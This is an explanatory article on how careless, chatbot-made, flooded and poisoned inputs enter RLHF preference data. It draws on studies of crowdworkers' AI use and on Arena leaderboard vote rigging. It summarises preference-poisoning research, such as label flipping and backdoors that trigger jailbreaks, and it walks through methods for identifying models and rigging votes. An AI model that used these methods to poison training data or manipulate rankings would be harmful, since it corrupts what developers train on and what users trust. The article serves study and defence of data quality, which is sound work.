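# Contaminated preference data: how automated and adversarial inputs enter human feedback, what they do to reward models, and how they are screened out

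## What is a preference dataset, and what counts as contaminating one?

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgments about an AI model's answers. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, but that alone does not teach it to follow instructions well. Developers therefore show people several answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and use these judgments to train the model to give more answers like it. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. By 2023 it had become the main way of fine-tuning language models before release, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023).

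The method depends on the quality of the judgments behind it. Contamination is any input recorded in a preference dataset as a person's honest judgment when it is not one. A worker may click without reading, or pass off a chatbot's answer as their own. Bots may cast votes, and an attacker may plant records to change what the model learns.

### From two responses to a trained model

The basic record in a preference dataset is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred response. Suppose the prompt asks whether it is safe to eat yesterday's cooked rice. Response A says yes, if the rice went into the fridge soon after cooking and is reheated until steaming hot. Response B says yes, rice keeps for ages. An annotator (a person, paid or volunteer, who labels comparisons) picks A, so the label marks A as preferred.

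In practice developers collect these lines in batches. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling firm ScaleAI, and picked them with a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which saves a lot of money, but one inattentive ranking can then put 36 unreliable lines into the data.

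The next step is a reward model, which learns from the comparisons to give any response a score that predicts human preference. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, $r(x,A)$ is the score of response $A$ to that prompt, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both scores does not change it.

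Training then searches for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $x_i$ is the prompt of comparison number $i$, $y_i^{w}$ is its preferred response, $y_i^{l}$ is the rejected one, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model $r_\theta$.

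Suppose a half-trained reward model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69 people in 100 would choose A. A label for A gives a loss of 0.37. If the annotator clicked B by mistake, the loss would be 1.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores determines how strongly a label shifts them in training, and it has size 0.31 for the true label and 0.69 for the false one. A false label that contradicts what the model has already learned therefore shifts the scores more than twice as strongly as a true label that agrees with it.

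In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. No person compares these responses, so if bad labels have trained the reward model to give high scores to breezy advice about leftovers, no one corrects the error at this stage.

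Two newer methods leave out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which keeps the loss above but replaces the score with $\beta \log [\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model in training gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model must stay near its starting point. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) also drops the pairs and trains on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed it for single ratings because these are cheaper, faster to collect and more plentiful than comparisons, and *KTO* reports that it matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO can therefore train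 directly on thumbs-up ratings from a chat product.

### Four reasons why a record may be false

Careless labels come from annotators who are bored or short of time. Many also earn a fixed sum per example, which Casper and colleagues observe gives them a reason to cut corners. These annotators click at random or follow a habit, such as always choosing the first response.

Annotators also often submit machine-made labels to save effort, by giving both responses to a chatbot and reporting its verdict. Casper and colleagues described this as increasingly common in 2023. A careless click on the rice question is close to random, whereas the chatbot's verdict will usually look sensible and may well be right. But it defeats the purpose of asking a human, because it records the chatbot's preferences under a person's name. Preference data are an obvious target because the worker only has to submit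 a number. In one of the datasets in *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), labelers scored comparisons from 0 (A clearly better) to 4 (B clearly better), answering about 180 questions each on average.

Flooding means submitting many votes or ratings through bots or coordinated accounts to outnumber honest contributors. Each vote may look ordinary by itself. Someone may flood a public vote to make a product look popular, without considering the models that will later train on the result.

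Poisoning is contamination designed to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants, for instance by favouring one brand or by dropping its safety rules whenever a secret word, the trigger, appears in a prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, study an attacker who reverses a small number of labels to promote or demote a chosen outcome. An attacker who can see enough of the data picks the records where a false label will have the most effect, whereas careless errors fall on whatever records the careless worker was assigned. The rate of ordinary labelling errors in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to its safety. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also distinguishes adversarial poisoning from the noise that preference data always carry because the task is hard, experts are scarce and annotators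 differ.

These motives can overlap. Wu and colleagues list fake accounts, botnets and bribed annotators among the ways an attacker might insert labels, and a botnet that votes in order to change a model is both flooding and poisoning. The dataset also doesn't record the motive behind a vote. Suppose response B wins the rice comparison five times, producing five identical lines in the dataset. One annotator did not read the responses, one asked a chatbot that got it wrong, one was a bot, one wants the assistant to be lax about food safety, and one honestly liked the shorter answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels, because there is no correct answer to check a preference against and an odd label may just be an odd preference.

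### How much of the record the contributor controls

Motive tells a developer what a contributor wants. How far the contributor can get depends on which parts of the comparison they can write.

Contributors have the least control when the developer supplies the prompt and both responses, and they only label which response is better. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider a malicious annotator in this position arguably the most realistic attacker on preference training, and their analysis lets the attacker do nothing but flip labels. Careless and machine-made labels usually belong in this category too. Controlling only the label limits what an attacker can do. For example, an attacker who wants the assistant to recommend a certain brand of rice cooker cannot reward that directly if neither response mentions that brand.

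An annotator who both writes the prompt and sets the label has more ways to contaminate the data than one who only sets the label. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assume an attacker who contributes prompts, sees two responses to each from the developer's model, and labels one as better. They modelled this setting on the dataset Anthropic released in 2022, in which a single annotator chose the prompt and ranked the two responses for each record. They note that giving the two jobs to different people could make the data more robust, and that Anthropic did not try this because one annotator per prompt gave good results.

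An annotator who writes the prompts can influence the responses they choose between, because strange requests produce strange responses. Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer reuses the prompts in the reinforcement-learning step, so the attacker's wording enters a second round of training. Ordinary users of a chat product are in nearly the same position as that annotator. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) relies only on prompts and ratings, with no direct control over the responses or the training system.

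For InstructGPT, OpenAI did more to separate writing prompts from ranking responses. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier models, and Ouyang and colleagues capped the number from any one customer at 200. Hired contractors ranked the responses, so a customer could put a loaded prompt into the data but could not choose which response won. However, the contractors also wrote some of the prompts.

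In the widest case, the contributor supplies the whole comparison, with the prompt, both responses and the label. An attacker can then write a response containing the rice-cooker advertisement and mark that response as preferred. Kusaka and colleagues treat an attacker who inserts or replaces entire records as a separate and stronger adversary. Someone who publishes a dataset or adds records to an open one can do this, but a hired annotator who sees responses on a screen cannot.

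### Disagreement, declared AI feedback and leaked tests

Honest annotators often disagree, and their disagreement is not contamination. The contractors who trained InstructGPT had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Some prompts have no single right preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such disagreement because it predicts only the probability that response A will be preferred to response B. If that probability is 69%, nearly a third of the honest labels favor B, and a developer who discarded every minority label would be discarding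 real opinions.

A harder case is the annotator who reads both responses, has no view, and picks one because the form requires a choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "non-attitude", a term from research on opinion surveys, and distinguishes it from preferences made up on the spot, artifacts of how the question was put, and genuine preferences. Annotators may also interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both can be consistent in their answers. None of these annotators is pretending, so they don't contaminate the data in the sense used here, although a non-attitude gives a reward model no more information than a careless click.

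Careless annotators and conscientious ones without a settled opinion are also hard to tell apart, since both give inconsistent answers. In tests on two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators and found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, while average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These results don't show how many of the removed annotators belonged to each group, and a developer might want to treat the two groups differently.

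AI feedback that a developer openly chooses is not contamination either. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) describes an Anthropic method in which people write a list of principles, a "constitution", and a language model applies it during training. The wisdom of this method is open to question, but the developer knows where the labels came from, can choose the model that gives them, and can look for its biases. When a paid annotator secretly uses a chatbot, the developer might get the same labels but believe that they came from a person.

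"Contamination" also has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, the leak of test questions into a model's training data, which inflates the model's test score. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) is a taxonomy of that problem. Test leakage distorts the measurement of a model, whereas contaminated preference data change what the model learns to do.

### Where the judgments come from

Most published work relies on paid annotators. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models and found that almost all used crowdworkers, from suppliers such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Upwork and ScaleAI, for training, evaluation or both. Paying per item encourages careless and machine-made labels. Poisoning is less of a risk, because an attacker has to get hired or bribe an existing annotator, and Wu and colleagues point out that the attacker's budget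 limits how many labels this can buy. The developer also knows at least roughly who did the work, and can test annotators beforehand or stop paying them.

The public is a cheaper source of preference data. Users of a chat product rate its answers, visitors to a website vote between two models, and people on forums such as Reddit upvote replies without knowing that their votes may become training labels. Casper and colleagues warned that cost would push companies towards free data from product users, and that such data could be biased or poisoned. Flooding is mostly a risk with public data, because opening another account costs little and nobody interviews the voters. The same is true of poisoning by people who control both the prompt and the rating. Forum data may be more exposed, because users write the replies as well as vote on them, so someone with enough accounts could supply every part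 of a comparison. Machine-made labels in the strict sense seem less likely, because an unpaid user gains nothing by asking a chatbot which answer to like.

The remaining source is finished datasets that somebody else collected. Rafailov and colleagues note that, in practice, one would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering new judgments. Ethayarajh and colleagues name three that academic research often uses: Anthropic's data, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and OpenAssistant. A reused dataset keeps any contamination from its original collection, whether careless, machine-made or flooded. Reuse also gives attackers an obvious opportunity for whole-comparison poisoning, since the person who prepares the file decides everything in it. The developer who downloads the file usually can't check for these problems, because the annotators are gone and the file may contain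 little beyond prompts, responses and labels.

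## How much paid feedback comes from machines or careless workers?

Researchers can't observe the annotators of finished datasets, so the best guide to contamination in paid feedback is how paid workers behave in studies, which several research groups have run since 2023. Their estimates of the share of workers who use a language model to complete written tasks range from under 10% to over 80%, and the marketplace that supplied the workers seems to matter most. There is much less evidence on comparison tasks.

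### What a worker gains by cheating

As an invented example, suppose a platform pays 50 cents per comparison, and reading the prompt and both responses properly takes two minutes. An honest worker earns $15 an hour. A worker who pastes everything into a chatbot and reports its verdict might take 40 seconds and earn $45 an hour, while one who clicks at random after ten seconds earns $180. The order probably holds for many short tasks. Random clicking pays best when nobody checks the work, but once somebody does, using a chatbot becomes attractive because its answers will usually pass.

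The usual checks remove careless workers' labels but leave machine-made ones in place, which raises the machine-made share of the labels that remain. Survey designers plant questions that catch people who aren't reading, such as an instruction to tick "disagree" in a certain row. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) points out that language models pass such questions easily, arguably better than people do.

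Platforms also rely on reputation. Xu and Malkin recruited only workers with an approval rate above 98%, and those on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, also needed at least 100 approved jobs. But an approval history belongs to an account, so the filter can't detect when someone else has bought or borrowed the login. Xu and Malkin did not study trade in accounts, but they found that 40.8% of one group of MTurk workers came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, a rival platform geared to academic research. They read this as a possible sign of coordinated work, though people who happen to share a network or a VPN service would produce the same pattern.

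### The 2023 estimates

An early measurement dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) re-ran an old MTurk task in which workers condense abstracts from a medical journal to about 100 words. They paid $1 for a job they expected to take about four minutes, and had 46 summaries after removing duplicates.

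To find machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on 320 summaries by ChatGPT and on human texts from the original run of the task, years before ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test texts correctly. A script on the task page also logged every keystroke, including copying and pasting, so they could check the classifier's results against what the workers had done.

The classifier estimates the probability that a model wrote each summary. With a cutoff of 50%, it counts 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as model-written, and with a cutoff of 98%, it counts 15 (33%). These two cutoffs produce the well-known estimate of 33–46%, and with sampling error the confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%. The keystroke log agrees reasonably well with the classifier. Five workers typed their summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five summaries human-written. Of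 13 pasted summaries that reused very little of the original abstract, it labeled ten model-written.

The task was close to a worst case. Veselovsky and his co-authors chose it because it is laborious for people but quick for a chatbot, and they said it was unclear how well the result would apply to other tasks. They also did not tell the workers to avoid language models, so some may not have thought of using one as cheating.

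A month later, much the same team gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33–35% used a language model, depending on how they turned the classifier's probabilities into a count. They then recruited 720 more workers for a trial of deterrents, which cut use by about half. Among workers who faced no deterrent, the measured rate depended on the method. The classifier put it at 27.6%, 15.8% admitted use when asked, and a strict check for signs such as an impossibly fast finish or stray text from ChatGPT's web page in the pasted answer caught 10.9%.

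### What people admit

The 34% figure often cited for Prolific is the share of participants who reported using language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions in a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an account of the study for Stanford's business school, reports that it questioned around 800 people. About two-thirds said they never did this, about a quarter did it sometimes, and fewer than 10% did it very frequently. Because the 34% includes occasional users, the share of answers that a model wrote must be lower, if everyone told the truth.

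Not everyone who uses AI admits it. The researchers promised that an admission would not affect anyone's chances of further work, which should have encouraged honesty. But in the Prolific trial of July 2023, only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the strict signs admitted it. Two years later, all 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. Denial lowers the 34% figure and occasional use raises it, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

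The most common reason people gave for using a chatbot was wanting help to express their thoughts, and many used one when they found the instructions unclear. Someone who has an opinion and gets a chatbot to phrase it is still reporting an opinion. That reason mostly doesn't apply when annotators only choose between answers, because they have nothing to phrase. An annotator who consults a chatbot for that task is asking which answer to prefer. Unclear instructions would tempt annotators just as much in this kind of task.

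### Estimates since 2023

Detectors show that AI use in ordinary surveys rose after ChatGPT, but they don't reliably measure how common it is. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used language models to judge whether answers from four surveys in 2021 and three in 2023 and 2024 looked machine-written. GPT-3.5 flagged 30.55% of the later answers and 6.16% of the 2021 answers. The 2021 flags were presumably all false alarms, since few people had access to such tools then. GPT-4, though a stronger model, was less accurate, flagging 42% of the 2021 answers and 54% of the later ones. Across the four models tested, the increase ranged from 11 to 29 percentage points. Another method, which counted only answers that very closely matched ready-made chatbot answers, flagged about 2% of the later ones. The 30% figure therefore comes from one detector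 with a known error rate, and it combines surveys with very different rates, which were 49% on MTurk in July 2023, 18% on Prolific in March 2024 and 25% on MTurk in June 2024.

Participants' behaviour can be used instead of writing style to detect machine-written answers, but it is also ambiguous. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. They call some of the answers obviously machine-written, but offer the 45% figure as an illustration. It is best read as an upper bound on machine use, because people also copy text for other reasons, such as looking up a word.

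Xu and Malkin tightened the rule. They ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and counted a participant as a suspected model user on any of these grounds:

- the participant copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from outside;
- the participant pasted into every open question;
- the pasted text contained a remnant of a chatbot's interface (one person pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" and then deleted them before submitting);
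- the participant said so when asked.

This rule flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk as suspects, in the same survey with the same entry requirements. Each sample had only about 50 people, so the 8% is four people, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Survey length made no detectable difference, and a ten-minute version on Prolific produced one suspect in 50.

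Xu and Malkin acknowledge that they have no ground truth for these numbers. The rule would miss someone who photographs the screen and retypes a chatbot's answer, and it would wrongly flag someone who drafts everything in a separate editor. It also counts anyone who reported using AI, as 38.8% of participants on MTurk did. Some of them may have been careless workers clicking at random rather than chatbot users. But the pasting rule had already caught nearly nine in ten of them, so removing the self-reports would not change the estimate much.

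The Prolific figures of about a third in 2023 and 8% in 2025 can't be read as a decline, because the tasks were too different. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious, whereas most people can say in a sentence how they feel about a drone over the garden. The 2025 figure does suggest that a fairly well vetted workforce doing a short, interesting task produces little machine-made text, at least of the kind that leaves a trace.

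There are fewer measurements of plain carelessness, but the same study offers some evidence. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 MTurk workers, and 29.4% of the answers were useless, such as a "yes" where the question called for an explanation, or "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Some of these workers would presumably have hidden their lack of effort by pasting in a fluent chatbot answer if they could. MTurk had quality problems many years before ChatGPT, and a developer who removed every machine-made answer from such a pool would still have many useless answers.

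### What researchers have seen in their own data

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in natural language processing, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a model had written. This figure doesn't measure the share of answers affected, because a researcher with one suspicious answer counts the same as one whose whole dataset was spoiled.

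The figure may also be too low or too high as an estimate of how many researchers have seen machine-made answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen them, which could mean that newer researchers had run fewer studies or had not known what to look for. But people who worry about the problem were more likely to fill in a survey about it, as Velutharambath and colleagues concede. Nine of their 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI on the survey itself.

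Most of the 44 judged by eye that workers had used AI. The two most common signs, each named by 28 respondents, were an AI-like writing style and an unusually fast finish. Nineteen mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic, 14 noticed that different workers had submitted much the same text, and 14 spotted leftover formatting marks. Only five had used an automated detector. In nine cases the workers had volunteered that they used an AI tool, which is about the only conclusive evidence on the list.

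Completion time is an unreliable sign that a worker used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin expected suspected model users to finish sooner, but they took longer, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference was not statistically significant. Switching windows and pasting takes time, and workers may be juggling several jobs. A very fast finish is good evidence of a careless worker but weaker evidence of a chatbot, so a researcher who throws out only the fastest answers may keep most of the machine-made ones.

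Forty-one of the 44 had expected some model use before they collected the data, and 31 of those had taken precautions, mainly warnings (21) and attention checks (19). Ten had disabled copying and pasting. Of the ten who expected model use but took no precautions, half said they did not know what to do.

They also handled suspect answers differently, and some did more than one thing. Twenty-five excluded the answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six kept them in the data with no special treatment. Thirteen took no action against the workers, 17 rejected their submissions, and 17 blocked them. The six cases with no special treatment matter most to anyone who later downloads a dataset, because the person who collected the data suspected a problem that the file does not record.

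### Scale AI's work for Google

Academic surveys are a poor guide to the industrial labelling operations that supply commercial models, and those operations rarely disclose their internal data. A leak from Scale AI, the labelling firm that also supplied contractors for InstructGPT, gives a partial view. The firm ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems, and in June 2025 Inc. magazine published an investigation based on the firm's internal documents and interviews with former contractors. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, describes the investigation in detail.

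The programme was supposed to rely on experts in the relevant fields, but according to the documents, spam overwhelmed it between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale's definition of spam covered "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Because this combines careless and machine-made work, even a complete count of Scale's spam would not show how much of it came from chatbots. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool advertised as detecting ChatGPT's writing, which suggests that there was enough machine-made work to be a nuisance.

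Former contractors told Inc. that Scale paid many spammers because it had too few people to catch them, and that some who were caught came back through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that clients asked for workers with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The same manager recalled the firm assigning 800 spammers to the team at once. Memos called for removing or refusing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This would have shut out honest workers there and done little to stop anyone with a VPN.

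Scale's spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Landymore reports that Google did not respond.

Both accounts could be true. The documents are good evidence that the firm received a lot of spam, since it wrote memos about the problem. They are much weaker evidence of how much spam it delivered to Google, and only delivered work could have reached a model. The former contractors and the manager saw the incoming work. None of the published figures gives the share of delivered work that was spam, and the figure of 800 is one person's recollection. It is also unclear whether the spam included comparisons, since the definition quoted by Inc. is about writing.

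Other reports from that summer add limited evidence. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* on casilli.fr, the blog of the sociologist Antonio Casilli, describes mass hiring without proper vetting and tasks deliberately mismatched to workers to justify low pay. Its account of the hiring draws on documents leaked in June, so it doesn't independently confirm Inc.'s account. Business Insider reported separately that Scale AI had run projects for Google, Meta and xAI through public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarises that investigation, which covered thousands of pages in 85 documents. Anyone with the link could open the files, and some were editable. This supports the picture of loose controls but doesn't show how much of the feedback was spam.

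### Does any of this carry over to comparisons?

Scale was selling comparisons as well as text even before InstructGPT, and OpenAI bought the labels for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) from it. But no published study appears to have measured how many paid comparisons were labeled by a machine. Velutharambath and colleagues, who asked only about free text, note that little is known about how workers' use of models varies by type of task.

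Machine-made preference labels are hard to detect mainly because they contain no writing to analyse. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that detectors for machine-made text look for features of the writing, which a label on a five-point scale lacks. They tested a different approach on real human labels, but the cheaters in their tests were simulated, so their results don't show how common cheating is in practice. Logging behaviour would also help less than it does with text, because Xu and Malkin's rule depends mostly on pasting, and an annotator who consults a chatbot about a comparison can read its verdict and click without pasting anything back.

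An odd answer doesn't show that an annotator is cheating, because honest annotators disagree too. In the 2019 paper, even the researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on comparisons among four responses, where guessing would give 25%.

The closest evidence on clicking comes from the multiple-choice questions in the drone survey. One of them tested whether participants had understood a paragraph. Three current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected model users did, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used a chatbot for the writing, then clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. That would make sense, since clicking is already quick. The suspected users also gave significantly different answers to six of nine opinion questions. For instance, they were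 more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether these differences come from a model's leanings or from indiscriminate clicking.

Of the 46 suspected model users in that analysis, 41 came from MTurk, while nearly all the workers not under suspicion came from Prolific (calculated from the rates for each group). Comparing the two groups is therefore nearly the same as comparing the two platforms, so the analysis can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of being the sort of worker MTurk now attracts.

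If workers use chatbots mainly when they have to write, as seems plausible, the typical bad comparison from an open marketplace would be a careless click, and machine-made labels would be much less common than machine-made text. But reading a pair of long responses is slow, so a worker whose accuracy is checked could save a good deal of effort by using a chatbot, and even more by using a browser agent, a program that operates web pages on a user's behalf and removes the need for copying. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tried three browser agents on their survey and its variants, 90 times each. Anthropic's Claude completed it 35 times, Perplexity's agent 28 times, and Google's Gemini never. The agents often refused explicitly, on the ground that a survey wants a person's own opinion, and in most completed runs they disclosed that they were AI when the survey asked. Comparison forms usually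 don't ask. Xu and Malkin think that subscription costs and usage limits still make agents less profitable for workers than a chatbot in another window, and they found no sign that anyone had used an agent in their 2025 data.

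## How can bots or coordinated users distort votes and ratings from the public?

Unpaid members of the public have little reason to cheat to save time, so someone who submits false votes or ratings usually wants a particular result, such as a higher place for a model on a public leaderboard or a chatbot that repeats a certain claim. Researchers have found in simulations that a few hundred to a few thousand targeted votes can move a model up the best-known leaderboard, though the attacker has to go through many thousands of comparisons between models to cast them. They have also found that about a hundred ratings can make a small model favour a false news story in a two-option test.

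Developers collect public judgments through voting sites and through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products. On Arena, which opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and reads replies from two randomly chosen models. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes. Each vote compares two responses, whereas a thumbs rating covers a single response, which is the format KTO trains on.

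### Where Arena's votes go

Arena shares some of its data with the companies whose models it ranks. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a 2025 page that the site has since replaced, offered developers who tested unreleased models a sample of up to 20% of the votes. It also promised early access to data for "model providers who wish to improve their models". Arena still tells users that it may share their conversations with providers "working to improve AI" after removing identifying details.

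From July 2025, the site also committed to publishing every vote behind its leaderboard, with the names of the models. Nobody can train a reward model on that list alone, because it lacks the prompts and responses. The site said only that it might release some of those.

So developers can train on Arena votes, but these policies don't show which developers do. The case of Llama 4 comes close to showing that Meta did. In April 2025 Meta had a special version of the model on the leaderboard, which LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted on Willison's AI blog (2025). The statement doesn't specify whose preferences Meta used.

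Access to the data may also be uneven. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a review of two million battles up to April 2025, found that a handful of companies had received a disproportionate share of data and testing, and had privately tested many variants of a model before releasing the best one. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* defended the testing, saying that the site's policy had governed it since March 2024 and that every provider may test several variants. If the review is right about data, a few large companies would receive most of the false votes cast on Arena.

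### Recognising the model behind a reply

Keeping the models anonymous is supposed to protect the votes, since nobody can promote a model without knowing which reply it wrote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Several members of the Arena team took part in the study and supplied the software for simulating votes.

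The researchers put the same prompts to 22 models, 50 times each, and trained a simple classifier to tell one target model's replies from the others' using only word counts. On ordinary English prompts, it was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models they reported individually. With better-chosen prompts, such as maths questions or prompts in Spanish, its accuracy passed 95% for most models. Reply length alone gave about 69% accuracy. Asking a model to identify itself also worked more than 90% of the time, but Arena already discarded votes on replies that named a model.

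Huang and colleagues took about 1.7 million real Arena votes and added a simulated attacker, who votes for the target model whenever the classifier identifies it and otherwise abstains. The attacker needed 322 votes to lift the fifth-placed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to fourth, and 3,127 to lift it to first. The lowest-ranked model climbed four places with 381 votes, because low-ranked models tend to have fewer genuine votes to outweigh. The abstract's figure of roughly a thousand votes is a reasonable middle value, although pushing the third-placed model down one place took 3,125.

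These counts cover only the battles in which the attacker voted. With about 130 models on the leaderboard, any one of them appears in roughly one battle in 65, so the attacker has to start 18,000 battles to cast those 322 votes, and 206,000 to reach first place. At a minute per battle, 18,000 battles would take one person 300 hours, so the attack is more practical for bots or a large group.

The real number of votes may also be higher than the simulation's count, which appears to leave out votes cast when the classifier mistakes another model's reply for the target's. The researchers measured the classifier's accuracy on a set in which half the replies came from the target, but the target is much rarer on the site. A classifier that misjudges 5% of other models' replies would raise about six false alarms there for every correct detection. The simulation assumed that error rate, yet its vote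 counts are very close to the expected number of battles containing the target. The stray votes would be scattered over many models and mostly cancel out, but they would still add false comparisons to the data.

### Why a vote between two other models can move the target

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears passes up nearly every battle. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the attacker can also use battles without the target. Arena calculates its ranking with the same Bradley–Terry model that underlies reward models, but it scores whole models instead of single responses. It fits all the scores together to agree as well as possible with all the votes, so each model's score depends on the scores of its opponents.

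An attacker can raise a model's score relative to a rival's without voting on that model. In an invented example with three models, a model called Cedar has been compared 100 times with the target and 100 times with the target's rival, and has won 50 of each. The target and the rival have never been compared with each other, and all three fitted scores are equal. The attacker then casts ten votes for Cedar over the rival. Cedar has now won 60 of its 110 battles against the rival, which puts its score $\ln(60/50) \approx 0.18$ above the rival's. The target is still level with Cedar, so its score is also 0.18 above the rival's.

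On the real site, the target and the rival will often have met directly, and those votes stabilize the scores, so each indirect vote changes them less. But an attacker can cast an indirect vote in every battle. Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who identifies both models in each battle and picks whichever vote helps the target most. They first gave the attacker the models' names. With 20,000 votes, six target models, ranked 92nd on average, rose about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker relied on battles containing the target. Even when the target never appeared in a battle, the targets still rose five or six places.

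The smallest attack that Min and colleagues tabulate used 5,000 votes and raised those same lower-ranked models five places. These results support a more cautious figure than their abstract, which says that rigging "only hundreds of new votes" can improve a model's ranking. Models near the top were harder to move. Across the 22 models from Huang and colleagues' study, many of them among the leaders, the average gain was about two places, and GPT-4o mini, in fourth, did not move.

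In a more realistic test, the attacker had to recognise the models from their replies, on a smaller leaderboard with 25 models and about 23,000 votes. An attacker who knew only the public scores moved a model up three places on average, and one who could use the full voting history moved it up five. The small leaderboard probably made this easier, because each new vote has more effect when there are fewer existing votes.

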